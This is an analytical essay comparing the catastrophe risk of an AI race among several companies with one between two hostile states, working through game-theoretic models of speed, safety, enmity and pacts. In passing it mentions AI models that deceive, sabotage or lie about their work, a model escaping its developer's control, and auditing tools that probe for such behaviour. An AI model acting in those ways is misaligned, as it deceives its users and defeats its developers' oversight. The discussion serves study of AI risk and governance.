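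Much of this danger comes from the number of companies. If all six had an enmity of 0.3 toward every rival, the risk at a μ of 1 would still be 66 percent, compared with 81 percent when they have an enmity of 1 toward foreign rivals. Merging each country's companies into one national project, while keeping that enmity of 1 between the countries, would lower the risk from 81 to 67 percent.

The combined race depends on two doubtful assumptions. Companies may not share their governments' hostility, particularly if they sell to customers in the other country. The calculation also assumes that every company has private information, although companies in the same country probably know a good deal about one another. The 2013 formulas don't cover a competitor that can see only some of its rivals.

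The formulas also can't handle one-sided information between states. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports testimony by former officials that American agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. If the testimony is right, Beijing may know considerably more about American laboratories than Washington knows about Chinese ones. The state race would then fall somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases, but its risk might not necessarily fall between the risks in those two cases.

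Roussel and colleagues also object that a state is not a single decision-maker. An American president faces an election every four years and may favour a visible lead now over a safer result later. The calculation gives each government a single fixed level of enmity and leaves out elections.

The formulas also leave out luck. In the two-state model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, making the race less decisive, so that luck matters more, lowers the risk faster with public information than with private information. If the same is true of five companies, some luck would lower their risk more than the states' risk, and the ranking would reverse at a μ higher than 2.14.

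## The case that several competing companies are the greater danger

In the 2013 formulas, five mildly hostile companies are more dangerous than two bitterly hostile states only when skill counts for a lot in deciding the race. Two economic models from 2026 give a stronger reason to worry about the companies. One divides a fixed stock of resources among the firms, and the other gives each new firm its own stock. In the main version of each, adding a firm makes every firm put more of its effort into speed.

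### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm splits scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

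Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources. Two firms would have 50 each, and five would have 20 each. The total is the same, so any extra danger with five firms must come from how they use their resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the more firms there are, the more of the 100 units goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

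The reason is probably much the same as in the 2013 model, where a team with more rivals wins less often and so bears less of the risk it adds.

In practice, new competitors usually bring new money, so total resources rarely stay fixed. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below a critical level and increases it above that level. A cap on computing chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with few firms. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability.

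### Racing for a prize not worth winning

The critical market size is also the point beyond which reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff even for the firm that gets there first. An example with invented numbers shows how firms can end up racing anyway. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 200 in a disaster, including firms that stayed out of the race.

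With few firms and a 10 percent risk of disaster, being first is worth 70 on average. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 40 percent, being first is worth −20. A firm would turn down that bet if nobody else would take it. But if a rival takes it, the firm still has a 40 percent chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 80, and no chance of the prize. The firm therefore races, because an expected loss of 20 is better than one of 80. If five equal firms all do this, each can expect to lose 68, and all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

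The example assumes that the risk stays at 40 percent when one firm drops out. That is reasonable with five firms, since four are still racing, but much less so with two, because the remaining firm has nobody left to beat and can slow down.

Even so, the trap doesn't require many competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with only two. A catastrophe harms both players whichever of them deploys first, so the harm cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and a more severe catastrophe would not deter them more. Two rival states could be caught in the same way.

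Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support regulation out of self-interest as well as public spirit, because limits on the whole industry relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported an appeal for regulation from one of the leading companies. This fits the model but doesn't confirm it, since a leading company might also want rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

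### What it takes to slow a laboratory down

Gan gives each laboratory its own chips, so a new laboratory adds to the industry's total. Each laboratory always uses 5 percent of its computing for safety research, chooses how much to use for research into stronger models, and leaves the rest for its customers. Because the safety share is fixed, laboratories can endanger one another only by going too fast.

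Using a model of a given capability adds some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds some risk with each step up. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A laboratory that goes slowly is therefore exposed to each model for longer, but it knows more by the time it builds the next one. With Gan's main numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces total risk.

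How much would one more month of delay have to reduce the risk before a laboratory accepted it? Gan calls this amount the hurdle. If a common rule set the pace for everyone, the hurdle would be the monthly discount rate, r, which is the loss in value from getting everything a month later. He sets it at 0.25 percent. For a laboratory in a race, the hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, written n in the 2013 formulas. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the industry's total value. The contest sensitivity, κ, is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning that prize, so it corresponds to decisiveness.

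The formula comes from comparing what a laboratory gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. It gains r from getting its rewards sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Arriving earlier also adds to the industry's danger, but the laboratory's own model accounts for only 1/N of that danger, so the laboratory counts only 1/N of the added danger that a common rule would count. Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by N gives the hurdle.

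Gan uses three laboratories, a prize worth half of the industry's value and a κ of 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The first term is then 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing laboratory will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the risk by about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as a common rule would require. (These percentages refer to the monthly dangers added together, and are not points off the final probability of disaster.)

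### What each extra laboratory adds

The table sets Gan's results beside the hurdles from his formula. The race ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Share of computing for research | Length of race | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
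| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

The 75 percent risk for three laboratories is a scenario input, taken from the same AI Futures Project example as the 18 months. The table therefore shows how much the risk changes within the model when the number of laboratories or the rules change, but it is not evidence that three laboratories would cause a disaster three times in four. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 points, compared with 69 points when the starting risk is 75 percent.

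The risk is the same with four laboratories as with five only because the laboratories have reached the limit on computing for research. With 5 percent set aside for safety, no laboratory can use more than 95 percent for research, however high its hurdle.

Halving decisiveness lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, and removing one of the three laboratories lowers it to 53 percent. The effects are similar because each change lowers the hurdle to about 5 percent. Halving the prize's share of industry value has the same effect as halving decisiveness, since the formula multiplies the two. *Racing to Ruin* models a two-firm race in which the point by which both firms stop also moves later as the contest becomes more decisive.

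Customers' ability to switch to a better model when one comes along weakens the argument from numbers a little, because it may make a commercial lead less decisive than a military one. If so, the companies' race has a lower κ than the states', which could outweigh the effect of one or two extra competitors.

### How much a losing company keeps

Gan's numbers are also a reason to doubt the assumption that companies are only mildly hostile. In his model, a losing laboratory keeps its ordinary business, while the winner keeps its own and gains a prize worth three times as much. The loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has, which is an enmity of 0.75 in the terms of the 2013 model, compared with 0.3 in the main example for the company race.

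In the same formula, two states with an enmity of 1, where the loser keeps nothing, have a hurdle of 8.0 percent. That is slightly lower than the hurdle for Gan's three laboratories and far below the 12.5 percent for five. On these numbers, three companies race about as hard as two states that regard defeat as a total loss, and five companies race much harder.

The result depends heavily on the enmity of 0.75. With an enmity of 0.3, the hurdle for five companies drops to 3.6 percent, which implies a disaster probability of around 40 percent, compared with just under 75 percent for the two states. Two companies with an enmity of 0.3 would have a hurdle of only 1.8 percent, so the number of companies still matters. But five companies are more dangerous than the two states only if their enmity is above about 0.59. Gan's model leaves out what the competitors know about each other, which affected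 the ranking in the 2013 formulas.

The case against the companies is strongest if they lose a great deal by coming second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several ways an early lead could grow. A product with more users collects more data for improving it, a laboratory with better AI can use it to build the next model sooner, and customers whose assistants have learned their habits have more to lose by switching. If these effects are strong, a company that comes second could lose most of its value even though nobody there feels any enmity toward the winner.

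### Why one careful company changes little

In Gan's three-laboratory race, suppose one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the disaster probability falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. (The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the hurdle where it was.)

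As the number of companies grows, restraint by one is also less likely to lead the others to slow down. If one of N companies slows slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a company's ordinary business. With two companies this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the ordinary business, and with five, more than fifteen times. Below that level, the others have a reason to speed up.

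When there are two laboratories and one slows down, the other becomes the favourite and has less to gain from going faster. When there are five and one slows down, each of the other four gets a slightly better chance of winning a race that is still open, which can make extra speed more attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

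### Sharing every finding

Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capability, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. Each laboratory's discoveries would help its rivals as much as itself, so speed would no longer improve its odds of winning the prize. Its research would also advance a single shared technology, so it would bear all the danger that research added, where before it had counted only a fraction. The full effect requires both changes. Removing the contest while each laboratory keeps its own technology leaves a 12 percent probability of disaster.

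This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which pooling some of the teams' capability narrows the gaps between them and makes the race more dangerous. But in that model a team can still win by skipping precautions, however much knowledge it shares. Gan's laboratories can cut corners only by doing research faster, and under full publication everyone gets the results.

Companies publish far less than everything they discover. Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, but only some of it and only after a delay, and a laboratory whose discovery takes six months to spread has a six-month head start. Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. Publishing more to remedy the race between companies could therefore narrow the gap between the United States and China.

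### More laboratories, each racing less

The main version of Gan's model divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories. For a given research share, five laboratories together are no more dangerous than two, and each of the five accounts for a fifth of the danger. This isolates the effect of competition, but it fits the real world poorly, because a fifth laboratory building its own powerful AI presumably adds another chance for something to go wrong.

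He therefore tries a version in which each laboratory's danger stays the same however many others there are. The fraction of the danger that a laboratory counts no longer shrinks as the field grows, and the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value. As a result, the hurdle peaks at three laboratories and then falls. It is 7.5 percent with either two or five laboratories, so a laboratory in a field of five does no more research than one in a field of two.

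This is a fair objection to the claim that more competition always makes each competitor more reckless, but the larger field is still not safer. Five laboratories working at the same pace as two create two and a half times as much total danger. Gan finds that the overall risk rises with every added laboratory from one to five, although he presents this as a numerical result for his chosen values, not a general proof. In the 2013 model, however, extra teams can make a fairly safe race safer still under private information.

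### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi and colleagues study two firms, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. Releasing it shows for certain whether it is safe, while testing may miss a fault. A firm that releases first keeps the larger share of the market if its system turns out to be safe, and withdraws it if not.

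For example, suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe, and testing would always find a fault. In each period a safe product earns the market's whole profit of 1, and an unsafe one costs 1 in liability. The first mover keeps 90 percent of the market. If both firms wait, each can expect 0.225. If only one releases now, it can expect 0.305 and the other 0.045. If both release now, each can expect 0.175. Both firms therefore release untested systems, although each could expect to earn more if both waited.

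When testing is unreliable, the result can reverse. A firm can then learn things from a rival's release that its own tests can't show, so it may prefer to wait and let the rival take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead to fewer early releases than the firms would choose if they acted together. In their main case, where a system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, this can happen when the first mover would keep less than 75 percent of the market. Above that share, the firms can race to release instead.

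If an unsafe system would do society very great harm and the two periods matter equally, society is better off when neither firm releases early. The firms' reluctance to go first is then a good thing, and this part of the objection is correct.

But it applies only to disasters that leave other firms unharmed. In this model a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival's system fails, so no firm releases early once the chance of a fault is above about 73 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a disaster harms every firm, including those that took no part, and their firms keep racing even when the prize is no longer worth the risk. Their assumption suits a loss of control over a very capable AI, while the assumption that waiting firms are unharmed suits a faulty product. Choi and colleagues also model only two firms and leave out spending on safety, so their results don't show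 whether a third or fourth firm would make the others more cautious.

### Competing to be safe

A more direct objection is that companies compete partly on safety. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. His main evidence is Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model. A second model then scores that behaviour. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, with improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

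*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a standard model of competing firms in which accidents add to a firm's costs in proportion to how much its AI is used, as electricity and chips do. A firm with fewer accidents would have lower costs and could sell more than its rivals.

Both arguments are convincing for faults that customers notice or that companies must pay damages for. A business will drop an assistant that lies about its work, so its developer has good reason to fix it. But customers cannot tell from using today's model whether the next one will escape its developer's control, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody to collect damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) similarly expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in safety against many kinds of accident, but argues that the leading companies neglect research into possible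 catastrophes, and cites reports that they have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Rinehart's evidence also can't separate competition from other causes. Scores improved while companies were competing, but they might have improved as much with two companies, or with a single careful one. He treats Elon Musk's company xAI as "a different story altogether", even though it faced the same competition. He also accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

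Suppose he is right that competition produces better safety research. In Gan's model, gaining a quarter more safety knowledge each month would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the three laboratories kept their old pace. But each month of delay is now worth less to them, so they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

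## The case that two hostile states are the greater danger

Customers, courts and regulators can restrain a company but not two rival states, and each state may fear what the other would do if it won. That fear raises enmity, which is the main argument for considering their race more dangerous than one between companies.

### A laggard that gambles

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states over many periods. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of rising a level in every period. Each state knows the other's level. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and also more likely to cause a disaster. A deployment can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A state at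 level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

Winning scores 0, losing scores −e and a disaster scores −1. Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. The laggard has no safer version to fall back on, so it must either deploy something it barely understands or wait. If waiting means almost certain defeat, deploying is the better choice when:

ep > d

Here p is the chance that the attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster, and d is the chance that it causes a disaster. Ending the race spares the laggard a loss of e, but the attempt carries the risk d.

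In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, a state's most powerful version causes a disaster in 11 percent of attempts and a weaker version does so in 1 percent. If we assume that the laggard's most powerful version ends the race in 14 percent of attempts, through either disaster or victory, it wins in only 3 percent. The laggard then makes the attempt if its enmity is above about 0.8, so a state with an enmity of 0.9 does so even though it is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

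Solving the whole game with these values gives a disaster probability of 41 percent at an enmity of 0.9, though Stafford and colleagues do not do this calculation. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version with a 1 percent risk, and the probability falls to 7 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, the laggard never gambles, and the probability is about 7 percent whether or not it catches up.

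Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. The one tempted to take a short cut is behind but could still win by taking it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Whether that is close enough to tempt Beijing to take one depends on how much a slightly older system can do.

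The result still holds if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, if even level 3 carries some risk, and if more than two states take part. But the model fixes the speed of research, so a state that is behind cannot spend more to catch up.

### Why enmity works in one direction

Most of the other parameters have two opposing effects. Making a technology safer reduces the harm from each attempt but also tempts states to make more attempts. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, states hold back their most powerful versions when the risk of disaster is above about 20 percent. If researchers cut that risk to 16 percent, both states deploy those versions at every stage, and the overall danger rises.

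Enmity has no such second effect here or in the 2013 model. It changes only how much danger a state will accept to avoid defeat, not how dangerous any attempt is.

Therefore, if two races differ only in enmity, the more hostile one is never safer. The company race and the state race also differ in the number of competitors, so the argument holds only if the states are much more hostile than the companies. Whether they are depends on where enmity comes from.

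### What the loser misses and what the winner does

A rival's victory can be bad for the loser because the loser misses out on the benefits, or because the winner uses its new power to do harm. Suppose a team's own safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the loser keeps a share k of the value of winning, and the winner does it harm worth h, then enmity is:

1 − k + h

For companies, h is normally small. A winning company can take its rival's customers, but the law stops it from seizing the rival's offices or imprisoning its staff. A losing company can still have high enmity if k is low. The 0.75 implied by Gan's numbers comes entirely from what the loser misses out on.

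For states, k may be quite high. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that used the same approach. They conclude that a temporary lead brings little reward. A state could win for good only by crippling its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its AI research or credibly threatening to annihilate it.

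Arbel and Tokson intend this as an argument against trying to win. It also gives a laggard reason to be afraid, since it can't be sure that the winner would refrain from those things. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His fear is about h, and it could persist even if the benefits of AI spread everywhere.

Arbel and Tokson's estimate of k is open to dispute, because an AI that improves itself might turn a short lead into a lasting one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers it a real possibility, and argues that coding agents may already have begun the process of self-improvement.

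Hostility is also harder to fix than a low k. The pledge that Bova and colleagues study helps the loser even if no one becomes friendlier. If companies pledge half the prize to causes whose success they rate 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by three-eighths, or from 0.75 to 0.47 for Gan's companies. But a state that expects its enemy to break such a pledge gains nothing from it.

The difference between companies and states is smaller if AI becomes extremely powerful. Bova and colleagues note that a company with enough power might disrupt the courts and break its pledge. It might also do other things that the law now prevents, in which case its rivals would have the same reason to fear it as a state has to fear a rival state.

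### When defeat seems worse than disaster

Enmity is above 1 when h is greater than k, which means the loser would have preferred a disaster. Stafford and colleagues rule this out because they assume that the leaders of rival states would rather see the other side dominate the world than have both countries annihilated in a nuclear war.

In the 2013 formulas, two states with private information and a capability weight of 1 have a disaster probability of 67 percent when enmity is 1 and 78 percent when it is 2. If each state knew the other's capability, the figure would stay at 67 percent however far enmity rose above 1, because the second-place state already takes no precautions at an enmity of 1.

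A state with an enmity of 2 would be indifferent between a certain disaster and an even chance of winning or losing without one, which is an extraordinary preference.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who apply the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI. But as they explain it, the slogan meant risking nuclear war to avoid defeat, which does not require an enmity above 1. A state that faces certain defeat will accept a 20 percent risk of disaster in order to win if its enmity is above 0.2.

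Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may think that a disaster is unlikely, so this also doesn't show that he would prefer one to losing the race. Statements like his are evidence that officials will gamble, but moderate enmity combined with optimism about safety would explain them just as well as hatred would.

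### A disaster that does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a reason why even the prospect of an enormous disaster might not deter two states from deploying AI. In its model, each state can deploy a human-level AI at any moment, and the first deployment ends the race. More time spent on safety research makes the AI more likely to be safe.

Let V be the value of a safe AI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each state and I the cost of deploying. The follower, the state that does not deploy, gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

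Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The model assumes that a state deploys once leading becomes better than following. Both payoffs contain the expected cost of a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when the two are set equal. What remains is:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deploying costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 0.8, a disaster costs each state 200 and the winner takes everything. A state then prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but the leader's payoff is negative until V reaches 62.5. The paper calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. If a disaster cost 1,000, the lower threshold would stay at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 262.5.

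At an enmity of 0.3, the follower gets 70 percent of what the leader gets, and the lower threshold rises from 12.5 to about 71. If the two share the value equally, neither has any reason to go first. This supports the view that hostile states are more dangerous than companies.

If each state believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, the cost of a disaster no longer cancels out, and it gives each state a further reason to go first. Suppose a state gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. Going first reduces its expected cost of a disaster by 20, which is more than the 10 it costs to deploy, so it would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it. This reasoning is not unique to states, since the paper's examples of people who use it are Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who all run companies. But hostile states seem likely to have an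 especially low opinion of each other's precautions.

### Testing the cancellation

The follower's payoff includes the loss from a disaster only because its rival has already deployed. The comparison between leading and following leaves out a third possibility, in which both states wait and neither faces that risk.

The table uses the same numbers, with V at 40. Mutual waiting scores 0, and each state is assumed equally likely to be first if both deploy. Each cell lists the first state's payoff first.

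| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −40, −18 |
| **A deploys** | −18, −40 | −29, −29 |

A does better to deploy if B deploys, and to wait if B waits. Mutual waiting is therefore an equilibrium throughout the suicide region, because that region is exactly where the leader's payoff is negative. A worse disaster (a larger D) widens the region, which increases the range of values over which both states can safely wait.

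The paper keeps D in the calculation for nuclear war. A state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also refrains, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. For AI, however, D cancels because the paper assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival's acceleration is "the default". The paper's claim that a smaller AI accident would not slow the race depends on the same assumption. If both sides can wait, an accident that leads them to expect a higher D could slow the race.

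This objection has a good reply. Suppose both states expect V to eventually rise past 62.5, when each would want to deploy regardless of what the other did. Just before that point, each would rather go first at a small loss than probably come second. The same reasoning applies to the moment before that, and so on back to V = 12.5.

This reasoning holds only if each state is nearly certain of what the other will do. The next table shows the minimum probability a state must assign to its rival being about to deploy for deploying to be its own better choice.

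| Value of a safe AI (V) | Chance that the rival is about to deploy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 92% |
| 40 | 62% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 60 | 10% |

Waiting is easy to sustain when V is low, but a 10 percent suspicion is enough to end it when V is close to 62.5. The cancellation is therefore too strong as a general claim, though the danger it describes is real for states that distrust each other and expect the value of AI to keep rising.

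### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Much of the American case for racing treats the contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. According to Roussel and colleagues, critics of a ban on superintelligence argue that if the United States stopped and China did not, the United States would fall behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

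*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other. Decisive new weapons, the possibility of a preemptive strike and repeated play all worsen the outcome, although repetition often helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating later. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

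The objection is that AI doesn't have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If an unsafe AI would kill everyone, a state gains little by being the one that builds it. In the example above, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when V is above 62.5, where a state does better by deploying alone than if both wait. Below that, each state wants to wait if the other waits. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division. When the risk is low compared with the profits from a stronger technology, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

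Roussel and colleagues describe four situations that depend on C, the cost of a disaster relative to the value of a safe victory. Their formulas give the following ranges when luck plays a small part and two equally capable enemies run a 15 percent risk of disaster if they race.

| Cost of disaster (C) | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
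| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

In the fourth situation, one state is well ahead. Suppose its lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both adopt the same policy. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, and the laggard races even if the leader pauses. This model differs greatly from Stafford and colleagues', but here too the state that is behind takes the risk.

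Even if the critics are right about the payoffs, the race may not be safe. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm would always rather stop if its rival did, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low enough. They note that their model may apply to the United States and China. Two hostile states would probably trust each other less than two companies would.

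Another reply is that leaders act on the payoffs they believe in. If both states in the example put the chance of disaster at 1 percent instead of 20, the upper threshold falls from 62.5 to about 12, and the lower one is about 10. Almost any AI worth deploying would then put them in a prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent AI would be aligned. A government that dismisses the danger will race as if it did not exist, even though the danger is just as great.

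### Whether China is racing

A prisoner's dilemma also predicts that both sides will race, but whether China is racing is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, likewise points to the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

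American behaviour is mixed as well. The White House's AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance", but the government has loosened export controls on powerful chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that thought losing the race was almost as bad as a disaster would be unlikely to let its rival buy equipment that would help it win.

Some of the evidence about China is not reassuring. Wu's plan is a sign of ambition, though it comes from a company. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements are also weak evidence about a secret programme.

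Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could start one. Each country's investments look aggressive to the other, which invests in response, and both then have evidence that the race is real.

China's apparent restraint might also have a simpler explanation. If Beijing expects to copy American advances within months, it gains little by taking risks to be first. Its enmity would then be low for now because k is high, and it could rise quickly if American laboratories found a way to stop their discoveries from leaking.

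## The case that companies or states can hold back

The winner would lose everything in a disaster too, so a competitor that thinks the risk is high enough has a selfish reason to slow down. Whether it does depends on what it expects its rival to do and how soon it would notice if the rival sped up again. Three models from 2026 specify the conditions, one for companies and two for states.

### Racing and pacing

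In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop their technology, from a standstill up to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of that maximum. There is no danger while neither firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. When either firm's is ahead, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm can race at full speed, or it can pace, which means keeping level with safety knowledge.

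A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster jumps from zero to a constant rate, λ, once the technology passes the safety level. Two firms that both start at the safety level then face three possibilities.

| Risk of disaster (λ) | Equilibrium |
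|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both race or both pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Both pace |

Two firms progress faster when both race than when both pace, by 1 − g, and each unit of shared progress raises their profits by α − β. If the risk is smaller than (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. No promise to pace can last, because either firm would do better by racing forever, however the other responded.

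The upper boundary comes from the case where the leader's rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the pace of safety for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the risk λ until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so β does not affect the boundary. Above this boundary, the leader gains by slowing down alone, so racing at all costs is no longer an equilibrium.

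For example, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 15 percent, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The firms then race if the risk is below 2.5 percent a year and pace if it is above 10 percent. In between, each does what it expects the other to do.

If safety advances at three-quarters of the maximum speed, the boundaries fall to 1.25 and 5 percent. Better safety research therefore helps, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. But in Gan's model of three laboratories, better safety research makes the laboratories speed up, because each month of haste becomes less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the risk grows in proportion to how far technology has outrun safety, a race can remain an equilibrium however quickly safety improves.

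In the middle range, a firm that slows down alone may lose very little. In one illustration, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 1.5 percent less than one that races from the start. Because that is still a loss, a leader that is sure its rival will never slow down keeps racing, although both firms would be better off pacing.

The two firms can sustain the better outcome if each paces and threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. But firms that are free to bargain won't necessarily choose the safest arrangement. In part of the middle range, sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns pushing past the safety level than by pacing.

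Timing also matters, because technology that has got ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause. In the example, with a 5 percent risk and future profits discounted at 10 percent a year, the firms will wait for safety to catch up only if their technology is less than about 2.3 years of full-speed progress ahead. If it is further ahead, the wait would exceed 4.6 years, so both firms keep racing.

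### Hostility can make pacing easier

In the 2013 model, enmity always adds danger. The closest equivalent here is β, the harm a rival's progress does, and a higher β lowers the first boundary. If a year of the rival's progress cut profit by about 19 percent instead of the example's 15, the two firms could sustain pacing at a risk as low as 0.5 percent a year, down from 2.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula.

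Bitter rivals give up little by pacing, because when both race, each one's progress cancels most of the other's gain. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so they can't make that trade.

This somewhat supports the view that hostile states could hold back. But the upper boundary doesn't depend on β, so at any risk below 10 percent the hostile pair could still end up in a race. They would have good reason to make a pact, but each would have to believe the other would keep it.

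### When rivals cannot see inside each other's laboratories

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn profits, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks a pact can then race unseen for the whole lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't overcome.

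The next table applies their formula to the same example, again discounting profits at 10 percent a year.

| Risk of disaster a year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 3% | 11 months |
| 4% | 2.7 years |
| 5% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

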